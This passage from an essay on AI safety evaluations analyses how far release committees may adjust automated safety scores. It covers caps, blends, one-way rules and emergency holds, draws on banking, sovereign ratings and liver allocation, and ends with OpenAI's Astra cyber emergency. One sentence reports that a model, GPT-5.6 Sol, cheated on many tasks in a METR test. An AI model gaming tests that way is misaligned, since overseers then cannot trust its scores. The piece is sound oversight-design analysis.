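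The smoothing is harder to interpret. Supervisors may have recognised temporary changes and sensibly ignored them, but some of the smoothing could come from rounding or habit. If one of the four grades moves by a full grade, the average moves by 0.25, which is less than the third of a grade between neighbouring final scores. A team that simply left last year's score in place would appear in the data to have offset the whole change. In 2024, 74% of banks kept the same overall score. Bobeică and Oprică also tried a model that includes the previous year's score, and the four grades still had less weight than the formula gives them. This makes habit less likely to be the full explanation but doesn't rule out rounding.

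The regression explained only about 20–30% of the variation in judgement. The rest was specific to the bank or the team. It could reflect the local knowledge that constrained judgement is meant to let in or inconsistency between teams, and the regression can't separate the two. Bobeică and Oprică conclude that a second group of supervisors should check the scores to reduce unwarranted differences.

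The study shows that a cap can leave people with considerable influence, since nearly half of the movement in scores came from judgement that stayed within the rules. It doesn't test whether the final scores predicted banks' later troubles better than the plain averages did.

The scores affect how much capital banks must hold. A bank whose overall score worsened by a full grade typically had to hold about 0.27 percentage points more, other things being equal. The ECB has no automatic starting figure for this extra requirement, so Bobeică and Oprică had to use statistical patterns to infer what judgement had added.

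### Fitch's overlay on sovereign ratings

Fitch rates how likely governments are to repay their debts. It starts with a regression model that uses economic and political data to place each country on the rating scale, whose steps are called notches. A committee of analysts then applies a *qualitative overlay*, Fitch's term for adjustments that account for matters the model misses or captures badly.

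For years, Fitch's criteria have limited the overlay to three notches up or down in total. The committee may add or subtract up to two notches in each of four areas: a country's structural features, its economy and policies, its public finances and its external finances. Without the overall limit, four two-notch changes in the same direction could add up to eight notches. An AI safety committee that could adjust several parts of a test separately would need an overall limit for the same reason.

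A three-notch limit still allows large adjustments. If the model rates a country BBB, the committee can assign anything from BB to A. Many investors treat BBB− as the lowest acceptable rating, so the committee could put this country on either side of the threshold that matters most to its borrowing costs. The limit would prevent this only for countries whose model ratings are further from that threshold.

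Fitch can go beyond three notches in unusual circumstances. For governments rated CCC+ or below, which are at or near default, it uses written definitions of each rating instead of the model and overlay. A model built on ordinary experience is little use when a government is negotiating with its creditors, much as METR's test was little use once GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on so many tasks.

### Exceptions in liver allocation

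The US transplant system ranks most adults who need a liver by their MELD score, which runs from 6 to 40. A formula calculates the score from blood tests and other basic facts, and a higher score means a greater risk of dying within three months without a transplant. The formula doesn't suit every patient. For example, someone with early liver cancer may have fairly good blood test results but could lose the chance of a transplant if the tumour grows. The hospital can request an exception score for such a patient, and a board of transplant professionals reviews requests that don't meet the standard criteria for an exception.

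Regional boards used to handle these requests, and some approved them more readily than others. Exception scores also typically rose every three months, even if the patient was no sicker. Patients with exceptions could overtake others who were in more danger, so in 2015 the system began making most liver cancer patients wait six months for their extra points and capped their scores at 34.

In May 2019 a national board replaced the regional ones, and most exception scores stopped rising with time. The board now usually sets them three points below the median score at which patients in the area receive transplants. If the local median is 30, the usual exception score is 27, and it changes only when the median does. The board uses a local median because a score of 28, for example, might soon get a patient a liver in one city but not in another.

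This rule limits a patient's final score, not the size of the adjustment. In that example, a cancer patient with a calculated score of 10 would gain 17 points and one with a score of 24 would gain three, so both would have the same priority. The equivalent in AI evaluation would be to give a model a score in line with those of comparable models when its own test is unsuitable. This would avoid arguments over the size of the change, but the committee would still have to show that the models were comparable.

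The system has kept changing the reference point. In 2020 it began distributing livers by distance from the donor's hospital instead of within the old regional boundaries. Since 2022 it has also calculated the median around the donor's hospital, so that patients with standard exceptions competing for the same liver share a reference point. A patient's exception score can now vary between liver offers.

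The most urgent patients don't need a higher MELD score because they have a separate status that puts them ahead of patients with ordinary scores. Adults with sudden liver failure who would probably die within days can qualify for Status 1A, and some critically ill children can qualify for Status 1A or 1B. The conditions are mostly medical facts that others can check, so a hospital can't get this status just by arguing that a patient deserves more points.

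### What AI evaluation lacks

All four schemes produce a number before anyone applies judgement to the final result, and keep that number separate afterwards. Keeping it separate made it possible to count the FDIC's adjustments and to measure judgement in the ECB's overall scores. An outsider who knew only the risk level that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had settled on couldn't tell how much of it came from the tests. A developer could fix this with little effort by recording the level that the automated tests alone would imply before its committee meets.

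The people who decide are also outside the organisation they are judging. Banks don't adjust their own scores, governments don't vote on Fitch's committees, and a hospital must meet national criteria or persuade a board to get an exception. This doesn't remove every conflict of interest, since some governments pay Fitch for their ratings. But an AI developer's committee judges a product that its own company wants to sell, so we can't infer from these four schemes whether a cap would restrain it.

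The committees also differ in how many comparable cases they can see. The FDIC compares each bank with every other large bank, and a transplant board can use the scores at which hundreds of other patients received livers. An AI company sees its own models in detail but knows its competitors' models mostly through published results, which may come from different tests. A government institute that ran the same tests on several companies' models could more easily tell when one score was unusual compared with the others.

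Adjustments in banking also usually have more gradual consequences. Five points on the FDIC's scale make a bank's insurance somewhat cheaper or more expensive, while five points on an AI safety test can decide whether a model is released, as with the earlier model that scored 72 when it needed 75. Even if both scales were 60 points long, a 15-point cap may be harmless for setting premiums but far too large for a release decision.

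## Choosing the form and width of a cap

A cap of fifteen points may be far too wide for a release decision. The right width, and whether a fixed number of points is the best kind of limit, depend on how far off the automated score and the committee each usually are, and on whether the committee tends to err in one direction.

### Five kinds of limit

Let s be the automated score, h the score the committee proposes, f the final score and T the decision threshold. Higher scores indicate greater safety. On a test of dangerous skills, higher scores indicate greater danger, so all the directions reverse.

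A *hard cap* of c points accepts the committee's proposal if it is close enough to the automated score, and otherwise stops at the edge of the allowed range:

f = the value closest to h between s − c and s + c

A cap has to be measured from the original automated score. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, simulate young people who talk to a chatbot every day for 30 days. Each psychological trait of the simulated user is scored from 0 to 1 and can change by at most 0.2 a day, so it can go from 0 to 1 in five days. In the same way, a committee with a five-point cap could move a score by 25 points in five meetings if each meeting started from the last adjusted score.

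A *weighted blend* moves the score part of the way towards the proposal:

f = s + α(h − s)

α sets the committee's influence, from none at 0 to full control at 1. Koli, Kalra and colleagues (2025) use this rule in their company's software, described in *AI-Driven IRM*, which rates the risk that a client's own staff will leak or damage data. Security analysts who disagree with a risk score set a slider to the value they think is right. Over 60 days, they changed 12% of the scores.

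A *one-way rule* allows changes in one direction only. If that direction is caution, the formula is:

f = the lower of s and h

A milder version allows changes in both directions but caps each differently. The European Central Bank, for example, capped changes at one step better and two steps worse.

An *average limit* applies to many models together. If n models have gone through review, the average change may not exceed m points:

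(sum of f − s over all n models) / n ≤ m

This allows a large correction to one model but restrains a committee that raises nearly every score. However, the committee could lower a model from 95 to 87, which changes no decision, and use the eight points to raise another from 72 to 80. Counting only increases would close this loophole.

Finally, a *threshold ban* lets the committee adjust a score freely unless the change would cross the threshold, in which case somebody else must approve it.

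In the running example, the automated score is 72, the committee proposes 80, and release requires 75:

| Rule | Final score | Release? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap of 5 points | 77 | Yes |
| Blend with α = 0.31 | 74.5 | No |
| Changes towards caution only | 72 | No |
| Increases may average 2 points over ten models | 80, if 8 of the 20 points are left | Yes |
| Threshold ban | Below 75 until somebody else approves | Not yet |

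### Weighing the committee against the score

The 0.31 in the table comes from assumptions about accuracy. Suppose the automated score is typically off by 4 points and the committee by 6, where "typically" means one standard deviation. If neither leans up or down and their errors are independent, the most accurate blend gives the committee a weight of

α = 4² / (4² + 6²) = 16 / (16 + 36) = 0.31

and the final score is 72 + 0.31 × 8 = 74.5, so the model fails. Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, use it to pool results from seven medical questions, and note that it is the best linear combination of unbiased estimates only if they are independent.

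Under the five-point cap, the model scores 77 and passes, because the cap doesn't depend on how accurate the committee is. The capped score would still be 77 if the committee's typical error were 20 points instead of 6. It is the committee's proposal minus three points, not anyone's best estimate of the model's safety.

The blended result falls half a point short of 75, a gap that few people would want to decide a release. Its typical error is about 3.3 points, so without other information the chance that the true score is at least 75 is about 44%.

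Now suppose the committee leans towards release, so that its proposals are on average 4 points too high. The organisation should subtract this lean before blending, which lowers the proposal from 80 to 76 and makes the blended score 72 + 0.31 × 4 = 73.2. The capped score stays the same. Even if the organisation subtracted the lean first, the cap would allow the remaining 4 points and the model would pass with 76.

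Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A committee that reads the judge model's explanations, or relies on the same summary of the test, may repeat the judge's mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the best weight becomes

α = (4² − ρ × 4 × 6) / (4² + 6² − 2ρ × 4 × 6)

With a correlation of 0.5, the weight falls to 0.14 and the final score to 73.1, and the blend is hardly more accurate than the automated score alone. The weight reaches zero at a correlation of two-thirds and is negative above that, because a high proposal then mostly indicates that the shared error is upward. I doubt any organisation would write a negative weight into its rules, but it could reasonably decide that such a committee adds nothing.

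Blending also counts the automated score twice if the committee has already taken it into account. Suppose its members saw the 72, thought the responses themselves deserved 98, and sensibly compromised on 80. Their 80 is already a blend with a weight of 0.31, since 72 + 0.31 × 26 ≈ 80. To use a blend, the organisation has to ask for the committee's estimate before showing it the score.

The sizes of the errors are also usually unknown. In the example, the decision changes within a quite plausible range:

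| Committee's typical error | Weight | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.64 | 77.1 |
| 4 points | 0.50 | 76.0 |
| 6 points | 0.31 | 74.5 |
| 8 points | 0.20 | 73.6 |
| 12 points | 0.10 | 72.8 |

The model passes if the committee's typical error is below about 5.2 points. After 20 cases in which the true score later became known, an estimated error of 6 points would have a 95% interval from about 4.6 to 8.7, so even a fairly long record wouldn't show whether the model passes.

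The assumptions about the two errors can be checked without knowing any true scores. If the errors are independent and 4 and 6 points in size, the committee's estimates should typically differ from the automated scores by √(16 + 36), or about 7.2 points. If they usually differ by only 3, either the errors are smaller than assumed or the automated scores are influencing the committee's estimates. The check requires an estimate for every model, including those whose scores the committee does not want to change.

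### How wide a cap should be

The same arithmetic gives a rough width for a hard cap. A committee that weighed its own view correctly would typically move the score by 2.2 points (0.31 times the typical gap of 7.2). It would move the score by more than 5 points in only about one case in 40, so a five-point cap would block few justified changes. The organisation could lower the cap to about 4.4 points and still allow 95% of justified changes.

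The appropriate width depends heavily on how accurate the automated score is. With a committee that is typically off by 6 points:

| Score's typical error | Committee's weight | Cap that allows 95% of justified changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.10 | 1.2 points |
| 4 points | 0.31 | 4.4 points |
| 8 points | 0.64 | 12.5 points |

A single cap for all of a developer's tests would therefore be too loose for the precise ones and too tight for the others. These figures assume that errors follow a bell curve and that the test hasn't failed outright. Failed tests need a separate procedure, because a cap wide enough to correct them would hardly limit adjustments the rest of the time.

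A cap that allows justified changes can still allow unjustified ones. In the running example, the best estimate moves the score by 2.5 points, but the cap allows 5. A five-point cap lets the committee alone decide the outcome for any model that scores from 70 to just under 80. A two-point cap would narrow that range to 73 to just under 77.

A score close to the threshold is weak evidence of which side the model belongs on, so the committee's extra information is most useful there, but its bias is also most harmful. Narrowing the cap near the threshold would restrict both. A threshold ban works better because it still allows an adjustment based on that information if a second person finds it convincing. The second person must not share the committee's interest in a launch, because otherwise the approval would be a formality.

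A cap may also be tiny compared with the effect of choices it doesn't cover. In the tests by Baek and colleagues, one grading model gave marks about 13 points higher than another, on a 100-point scale, for the same diabetes treatment advice. Giving the graders a detailed marking guide lowered average marks by 8 to 50 points, depending on the question. An organisation that caps adjustments at five points should therefore settle on the grading model and its instructions before the test, or count the effect of a later change of model towards the cap.

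### When the committee wants a particular result

A blend relies on the committee reporting what it believes. A committee that knows α is 0.31 and wants the model released can raise the final score just above 75 by proposing 82 instead of 80. If it proposes 98, the final score is the 80 it wanted. On a scale from 0 to 100, a committee willing to exaggerate can reach any final score between about 50 and 81. The blend then works like a hard cap of almost 9 points upwards and 22 downwards, which is wider than the five-point cap that looked lenient. An organisation that uses a blend should put a hard cap on top of it.

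Economists study this as a *delegation problem*. A principal with authority must rely on a better-informed agent with different aims, and decides in advance which choices to allow. A safety score is a single decision along one scale. Frankel (2019), in *Selecting Applicants*, cites two early delegation papers by Holmström (1977, 1984) as examples of work on this kind of decision.

In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) give a general solution for a principal who can't observe what the agent knows and can't vary the agent's pay according to what the agent reports. The principal can commit to a set of permitted decisions, from which the agent picks a favourite. The agent's bias may change with the circumstances. They find that if the two sides' preferences are similar enough, the best set is an interval, with no gaps. A hard cap creates such an interval around the automated score.

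A simplified case shows why a committee with a known bias needs a limit on its adjustments in only one direction. Suppose that when the automated score is 72, the true score is equally likely to be anywhere from 64 to 80. The committee learns the true score but wants the final score to be 4 points higher. The organisation wants the final score to equal the true score, and its loss grows with the square of the error.

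Without a limit, the committee always reports a score 4 points too high. If the organisation forbids scores above 76, the committee still reports 4 points too high when the true score is below 72. When the true score is between 72 and 80, it reports 76, the average of the true scores in that range. The typical error falls from 4.0 points to 3.3. Forbidding all changes would raise the error to 4.6, because the organisation could not use any of the committee's knowledge.

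A lower limit would not help here. The committee would never report a score below 68, so a limit below that has no effect. With a limit of 70, a committee that knew the true score was 65 would have to report 70 instead of the 69 it wanted to report, which was already too high.

The best upper limit gets stricter as the lean grows. It is 74 for a lean of 6 points and 72 for a lean of 8 points or more, which leaves the committee no say. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek reach a more general result for a long-lived principal who deals with a series of short-lived agents. They find that, with squared losses and a small, constant lean, a single-threshold rule is best for almost every distribution of the true value.

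If the organisation doesn't know how strongly its committees lean, it could offer them a choice of terms and learn something about their leanings from what they choose. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that if the organisation's losses rise steeply enough with the size of the error, the best rule is instead one cap for every committee, whatever the mix of leanings. Losses that steep are plausible in AI safety, where doubling the size of an error may make it much more than twice as bad.

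A committee may also know too little because it hasn't tried to find out more. Ball and Gao (2024) study agents who choose whether to gather information, and find that leaving a gap in the permitted decisions can help. The gap makes staying ignorant less attractive, while a cap still limits how far the agent can act on its bias. The US deposit insurer's minimum adjustment of five points creates a similar gap, although its stated purpose is different. But a committee that already wants to release a model might respond to a five-point minimum by simply changing the score by five points.

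These models fit a developer's committee imperfectly, because the committee doesn't learn the true score and its bias may reverse after a public failure. More importantly, the models assume a principal who wants an accurate score. A chief executive who also wants the launch has little reason to set a tight upper limit, so the argument applies better to a board or a regulator that sets the cap for the company.

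### Limits on the average

The hiring study by Hoffman and colleagues raised the question of whether managers should be able to overrule a test when hiring. Frankel looks for the best rule between full discretion and none. In his model, a manager picks a fixed share of a very large number of applicants. Everyone sees the test results, but only the manager knows how the interviews went, and nobody can check that afterwards. The manager cares about applicants' quality but also has favourites. The firm can't pay the manager for good choices, and it promises to accept whichever applicants the manager picks within the rules.

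If quality, test results, interview impressions and biases all follow bell curves, the best rule is to let the manager hire anyone, provided the average test score of those hired is high enough. A manager with stronger biases or less information should face a higher required average. Under some further conditions, a minimum average is still the best rule even when the firm doesn't know how biased or well informed the manager is.

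A company might apply this kind of rule to releases by requiring an average automated score of 78 among the models it releases. The committee could then release a model that scored 72 along with others that scored 76, 79, 80 and 83. That would be a strange safety rule, because a good employee can make up for a bad one in a firm's results, but four safer models don't help somebody harmed by the weakest one. Frankel's assumptions also don't hold here, since a developer releases only a few models a year and doesn't have to release a fixed share.

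They come closer to holding within one test, where reviewers may regrade hundreds of responses. An organisation could let reviewers choose which verdicts to correct but limit the net effect to, say, five responses in 500. The score could then move by at most one percentage point, which would partly prevent reviewers from using regrading to get around a cap.

### One-way rules in AI benchmarks

Some AI benchmarks already have rules that can only make a score worse. A program applies these rules to every answer, so they don't give a committee any power.

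*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on questions about lung cancer. An answer earns credit for correct points and loses some for errors, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the AI judges find a critical error, such as recommending a drug that the patient must not take, the whole answer scores zero.

Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) use a ceiling instead in *HandsOnAid*. They built a first-aid assistant that runs offline on a phone, and four AI judges scored its answers from 0 to 5. Their marking guide lists twelve kinds of dangerous advice, including removing an object stuck in a wound. An answer that contains any of them can score at most 1.

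One grading method that Baek and colleagues tested includes a veto. The grading model plays three judges, one of whom looks only at safety. If the safety judge's mark is at or below a set level, it becomes the final mark. Otherwise, the final mark is the average of all three. Suppose the veto level is 30 and the other judges give 90 and 85. A safety mark of 30 produces a final mark of 30, but a safety mark of 31 produces 69. The veto protects against averaging away a serious danger, but it makes the final mark very sensitive to small changes in the safety mark near the veto level.

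The mildest rule is in the companion study by Shen and colleagues. An AI judge scores each simulated day from 0 to 4, with higher scores for safer behaviour. If a day gets 0 or 1, the judge looks for earlier replies that led to the problem, and the program takes one point off each day that contains one. These corrections can only lower scores, with a hard cap of one point per day and a floor of zero. The final score is an average over 30 days, so taking a point off three days lowers it by 0.1.

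All these rules respond to a specific defect and treat every model alike, whereas a committee with a general power to be stricter might not. But they depend on the judges to detect the defect. At least one of the four judges found forbidden advice in nine of the 41 answers by Salvi and colleagues' fine-tuned model, while all four found it in only four. If one judge's objection triggered the ceiling for everyone, the ceiling would apply to more than twice as many answers as under a rule requiring unanimity. A false alarm would then remove most of an answer's marks, and the formula has no way to restore them.

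### Should committees only be able to make scores stricter?

A one-way rule is attractive because it doesn't require an estimate of the committee's accuracy or bias. Even if the committee approves everything, the automated score stands, so the committee can't release a model that would have failed on that score. The drawback is that the rule can block models that should pass.

Consider two models with true scores of 77 and 73, and a threshold of 75. The score and the committee have independent, bell-shaped errors of 4 and 6 points, and the committee moves the score as close to its own estimate as the rule allows. The chances that each model gets released are:

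| Rule | Unbiased committee: 77 | Unbiased committee: 73 | Committee leans 4 points to release: 77 | Committee leans 4 points to release: 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 69% | 31% | 69% | 31% |
| No limit | 63% | 37% | 84% | 63% |
| 5 points either way | 69% | 31% | 84% | 50% |
| 2 points safer, any amount stricter | 53% | 18% | 71% | 32% |
| Stricter only | 44% | 11% | 58% | 19% |
| Blend with α = 0.31 | 73% | 27% | 83% | 41% |

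The symmetric five-point cap has almost no benefit when the committee is unbiased, because in close cases it lets a less accurate estimate replace a more accurate one. When the committee is biased, it still releases the substandard model half the time under this cap. The one-way rule is much better at stopping that model, but with an unbiased committee it also holds back the good model more than half the time.

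A wrong release can do far more harm than a needless delay, but raising the threshold can guard against it with fewer needless delays than the one-way rule. With no committee at all, a threshold of 77.8 would release the bad model 11% of the time and the good one 42%, nearly the same as the one-way rule. A blend with the threshold raised to 77 would release the bad model just as rarely and the good one 50% of the time. So if the committee is unbiased and the organisation knows roughly how accurate it is, the harm from a wrong release is a reason to raise the threshold rather than to ignore half of what the committee says.

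The organisation can work out how far above the standard to set the release score by comparing the harm of a wrong release with that of a wrong refusal. If a wrong release is nine times as bad, it should release a model only when it is 90% sure that the model meets the standard. With the blend's typical error of 3.3 points, that requires a final score of about 79.3. An organisation that sets this margin and also adds a one-way rule is being cautious twice, perhaps without noticing.

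By this calculation, the one-way rule is the better choice when nobody knows the committee's lean. This is true of most developers' committees now, because they have no published record of how their changes turned out. In the table, the blend releases the substandard model 41% of the time if the organisation doesn't correct for the lean, and more often if the committee also exaggerates. The one-way rule releases it 19% of the time, and at most 31%, even if the committee approves everything.

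One-way rules also distort the scores. Taking the lower of two unbiased estimates gives a result that is too low on average, by 2.9 points in this example. Models would then look more dangerous in reports than they are, and reviewed models would look worse than unreviewed ones. Managers who noticed might lower the threshold to compensate, which would undo the protection. If a one-way rule is in force, reports should therefore show the automated score beside the final one.

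The committee may also stop looking for false alarms, because it can't do anything about them. The software built by Koli and colleagues learned from analysts' corrections. Its share of false positives fell from 42% to 30% after one round of retraining and to 17% after a second, and its share of missed threats fell from 18% to 12%. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the paper also gives 42% as the rate for an older system without machine learning, so it is hard to say how much the corrections contributed. Still, a rule that discouraged analysts from reporting false alarms would have removed half of what the software learned from.

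The committee can avoid that drawback by reporting a false alarm without raising the score of the model under review. Whoever maintains the judge can then fix the fault and regrade every model. Waiting for the new result is annoying for a developer with a good model, but it gives the developer a reason to help find the fault. As with a human sample, the reports should also cover harmful responses that the judge missed.

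Automatic caution doesn't always make the outcome safer. Salvi and colleagues added a safety gate to their first-aid model, which checked its own answers and replaced any it classified as unsafe with a general message to keep the person still and watch their breathing. The average score barely changed, from 2.34 to 2.32. The number of answers flagged by all four judges fell from four to two, but the number flagged by at least one stayed at nine. The general message could score at most 2, because someone with a bleeding patient needs to know what to do. Holding back a whole model can also leave people worse off if they keep using an older, less safe one in the meantime.

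A possible compromise is to allow small adjustments in the lenient direction. In the table, a committee that may add up to two points but subtract any number does about as well as the automated score alone if it leans towards release, and cuts wrong releases to 18% if it doesn't. It can also correct a small, well-documented error without waiting for a new judge. Whether two points is the right limit depends on the size of the errors, which the developer would have to measure. Until it has, an allowance of zero is easier to defend than one of five.

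## Emergency procedures for exceeding the cap

If a grader has wrongly failed a fifth of a model's responses, a committee with a two-point cap can't correct the score. An *emergency procedure* is a separate route, with its own conditions, for exceeding the cap or adjusting a score faster than the normal timetable allows. It lets the ordinary cap stay tight. Fitch's exceptions for unusual circumstances and the liver transplant system's special status for patients who may die within days serve the same purpose.

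Reviewers may need to exceed the cap because the grader is broken or because the model has a dangerous ability that the test doesn't cover. They may also need to exceed it because somebody needs the model urgently, for example when criminals are exploiting a software flaw that it could help repair.

A newly found danger calls for more caution, an urgent need for the model calls for less, and a broken grader can call for either. The procedure for adding caution should differ from the procedure for reducing it, because wrongly holding a model back and wrongly releasing it do different amounts of harm. Suppose a week's delay does 1 unit of harm, releasing a dangerous model does 100, and a week is long enough to find out whether the model is dangerous. Holding the model back is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1%, so the company should release it without waiting only if it is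 at least 99% sure that the model is safe. If people urgently need the model and the delay does 20 units of harm, being 80% sure is enough. A weak sign of danger can therefore justify a hold, but an early release needs either strong evidence of safety or a delay that would do a lot of harm.

### When a limit should come with an exception

Economists have studied when a rule should combine a limit with an exception. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2016) add a costly check to the delegation problem behind the earlier results on caps. The *Journal of Political Economy* published a later version in 2020.

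In their model, the agent knows the right decision but always wants a higher one. The organisation can pay for a check that reveals the right decision exactly. Under a *threshold with an escape clause*, the agent may choose anything up to a limit or ask for a check. If the check shows that the right decision is far enough above the limit, the organisation grants that decision. Otherwise it penalises the agent for asking.

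Many companies treat their managers' budgets roughly like this. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a similar arrangement in which governments may set tariffs freely below an agreed cap but can exceed it only after verification.

Halac and Yared prove that this is the best rule if the check is cheap enough and worth using at all. Checking every case is never best, because the organisation can save money by letting some agents take a low decision unchecked.

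When checks take more resources, it can be better to check only medium-sized requests and approve the largest without checking. In a safety evaluation, a committee would need evidence to raise a score by 8 points but none to raise it by 20. This would be a reckless way to release AI models, but it can work in theory because the unchecked increases are so large that a committee with a moderate bias wouldn't want them unless the true score was also very high.

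It also requires an organisation that keeps its promises even when they no longer make sense. The organisation would have to grant some agents more than the check showed to be right, because otherwise they wouldn't have asked for a check. If the organisation will instead do whatever looks best after seeing the result, the threshold with an escape clause is the best rule whenever checking is worthwhile. The same is true if the agent always wants as much as possible, regardless of the facts. Such an agent should have no discretion below the limit, so a committee that would release anything should get no ordinary adjustment, only a checked exception.

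The simplified committee from the discussion of cap widths shows how the check and the cap work together. The committee knew the true score, which was equally likely to be anywhere from 64 to 80, and wanted a score 4 points higher. The organisation's loss was the square of the error, and the best upper limit was 76. Suppose a check adds a loss of 9, the same as a 3-point error. With the limit at 76, a check is worthwhile only for true scores above 79.

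Once checks handle those scores, the ordinary limit no longer has to allow for them and can fall to 75. A limit of 75 makes checks worthwhile above 78, so the limit can fall again. The process ends with a check for every true score above 70 and a fixed score of 67 for everything else. The average loss, including what the checks themselves add, falls from 10.7 to about 6.8.

The committee loses all its discretion here because its bias causes a 4-point error, while a check is only as bad for the organisation as a 3-point error. If a check were worse than a 4-point error, the organisation would do better with the limit of 76 and no checks. The large number of checks comes from assuming that all true scores in the range are equally likely. If the automated score is usually close to the truth, the same reasoning supports leaving it unchanged unless a check shows that it is far off.

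The committee will also ask for checks that aren't worth doing. If the limit is 76 and the committee knows the true score is 78, it would rather request a check and get 78 than accept 76. The rule therefore penalises unnecessary requests. If the organisation won't impose penalties, Halac and Yared suggest that it may want to make each request burdensome for the agent. In a company, the agent might have to assemble the evidence or wait.

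The paper's model assumes a check that is always right, which no check of an AI system is. The paper predicts similar results for a check that is nearly always right, but doesn't prove this. If the check can give false results, the organisation will sometimes penalise an honest request. The paper's model also covers only exceptions in the direction that the agent already favours. For a committee under pressure to launch, those are exceptions that make an AI system look safer, so the model doesn't cover an emergency in which somebody wants to stop a launch.

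### What the check would be

If the automated grader is suspect, human reviewers check a sample of responses, including some the grader passed, without seeing its scores. This takes little work compared with a launch, so a committee would rarely have a good reason to skip it. If the test questions may have leaked, evaluators can run new ones that the developer hasn't seen. A danger the test doesn't cover usually takes longer to assess, because it may require expert attackers or laboratory work.

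An urgent need for access isn't evidence about the model, so it shouldn't change the score. Raising the score would record the model as safe when the developer had actually decided to accept a danger. Somebody has to establish that the need is real, that no safer model would meet it, and that the developer can restrict access to the people who have the need.

### The parts of a procedure

The two directions need different terms. One possible version, with illustrative time limits, is:

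| | Holding back a model that passed | Releasing a model that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A credible sign of danger that the score misses | A specific fault in the test, or an urgent need |
| Who may invoke it | Any one of several named people or teams | The committee, with the consent of somebody who has no stake in the launch |
| Evidence required first | A written reason | A completed check |
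| Immediate effect | Release stops and the score stays the same | None until the check is complete |
| Expiry | 7 days, unless reviewers extend it | 14 days for urgent access |
| Later review | By people who didn't invoke it | By people who didn't invoke it |

The trigger has to be specific, or people will claim an emergency whenever the cap is inconvenient. Halac and Yared describe how Germany tightened the escape clause in its limit on government borrowing. Until 2010 the clause covered a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could describe many ordinary recessions. It now covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and have a major effect on its finances. Parliament must approve both the exception and a plan to pay down the extra debt. An AI developer could also require that an emergency be outside its control, so that a launch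 date it had set itself would not qualify.

A hold needs an expiry date so that one worried employee can't block a model forever, but a developer can simply wait out a fixed limit, such as seven days. Letting independent reviewers extend the hold avoids both problems, provided they have the staff to finish the work.

Urgent access should end automatically. A developer can easily arrange this when it runs the model on its own computers, but it can't once it has published the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. An urgent need therefore can't justify publishing the weights of a model that failed.

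The later review checks whether the trigger was met and looks for recurring reasons for exceeding the cap. If a committee declares the same grader broken three times in a year, the developer should replace the grader instead of granting a fourth exception.

### The same model in both directions

In the running example, the model scores 72 and needs 75 to pass, but the committee thinks the right score is 80. With a two-point cap, the committee can raise the score only to 74, so the model fails and the committee invokes the emergency procedure. People then label 200 of the 500 responses, chosen at random, without seeing the grader's verdicts.

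Suppose they find 18 responses that the grader wrongly failed and 2 that it wrongly passed. The difference is 16 out of 200, or 8 points, which raises the score to 80. The margin of error for this correction is about 3 points either way, so the whole range is above 75 and the model passes. The committee was right, but the score is now calculated from the sample and the committee can't change it.

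If the committee had found 10 wrongly failed responses and 8 wrongly passed ones, the corrected score would have been 73. The model would still have failed, even though the committee could have shown 10 real grading mistakes that lowered its score.

Suppose instead that a network security team needs the model this week to deal with an attack. The score stays at 72, and the model still hasn't passed. Once someone with no stake in the launch has confirmed the need, the developer gives that team access for 14 days.

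As an example of lowering a score, suppose a model passes with an automated score of 80. The day before release, a tester finds that the model often gives harmful answers to disguised requests, which the test didn't include, and thinks 72 would be a fairer score. If a five-point cap applied to reductions too, the committee could lower the score only to 75, and the release would go ahead. Under the emergency procedure, the tester can stop the release for seven days by giving a written reason.

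During that week, evaluators try 100 disguised requests and get only 40 safe responses. If they add these to the original 400 safe responses out of 500, the score is 440 out of 600, or 73, and the model fails. If they had tried only 50 disguised requests and gotten 20 safe responses, the score would be 420 out of 550, or 76, and the model would pass. The failure rate on disguised requests is 60% in both cases, so the reviewers should decide whether that rate is acceptable instead of relying on the new average.

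### OpenAI's fast track

OpenAI (2023) made its Safety Advisory Group responsible for a fast-track process for emergencies. Ordinarily, the company's Preparedness team sent a monthly report to the group, leadership and the board. If a severe risk developed quickly, for example because the company's understanding of a model's safety had changed, the team could ask the group to process a report urgently. The group's chair was also supposed to coordinate any immediate reaction with leadership.

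OpenAI kept the fast track almost word for word in the 2025 version, but changed who may request it from "the Preparedness team" to "we". That wording doesn't make clear whether a researcher who finds something alarming the night before a launch may request it. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework, but the framework doesn't provide for a pause while the company investigates.

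In both versions, the fast track sensibly applies only when risk is rising, so nobody can use it to hurry a release. But the fast track mainly speeds up the ordinary decision. It has no deadline, no automatic hold while the group deliberates, and no later review by other people.

In 2023, OpenAI also planned to run safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. Staff would practise their default response to a fast-moving emergency, including how to withstand pressure from the business and the company's culture. The 2025 version gave the drills lower priority, and OpenAI explained that it was moving towards continuous attacks on its own safeguards and assessments of how well they work. That work is useful, but it doesn't test whether an executive will stop a launch at short notice, as a drill does.

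Axios's report on the rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026 covers stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards but not the fast track, so it is unclear whether the fast track will remain after a second revision.

### The Astra emergency

In early August, a few days of internal tests at OpenAI showed that Astra had become much better at programming and hacking. Based on these results and expert assessments, the company concluded on 6 August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) made this public the next day.

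The company paused some of the Astra work and, from 7 August, monitored the model whenever it used tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that this monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing required. According to Axios, on 18 August a significant number of Astra and cybersecurity workloads were still on hold until they could meet a tougher standard.

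After more tests, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, making it the first model the company had put at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them with little human direction. On 3 September, OpenAI began a restricted release of the model as GPT-6 Astra.

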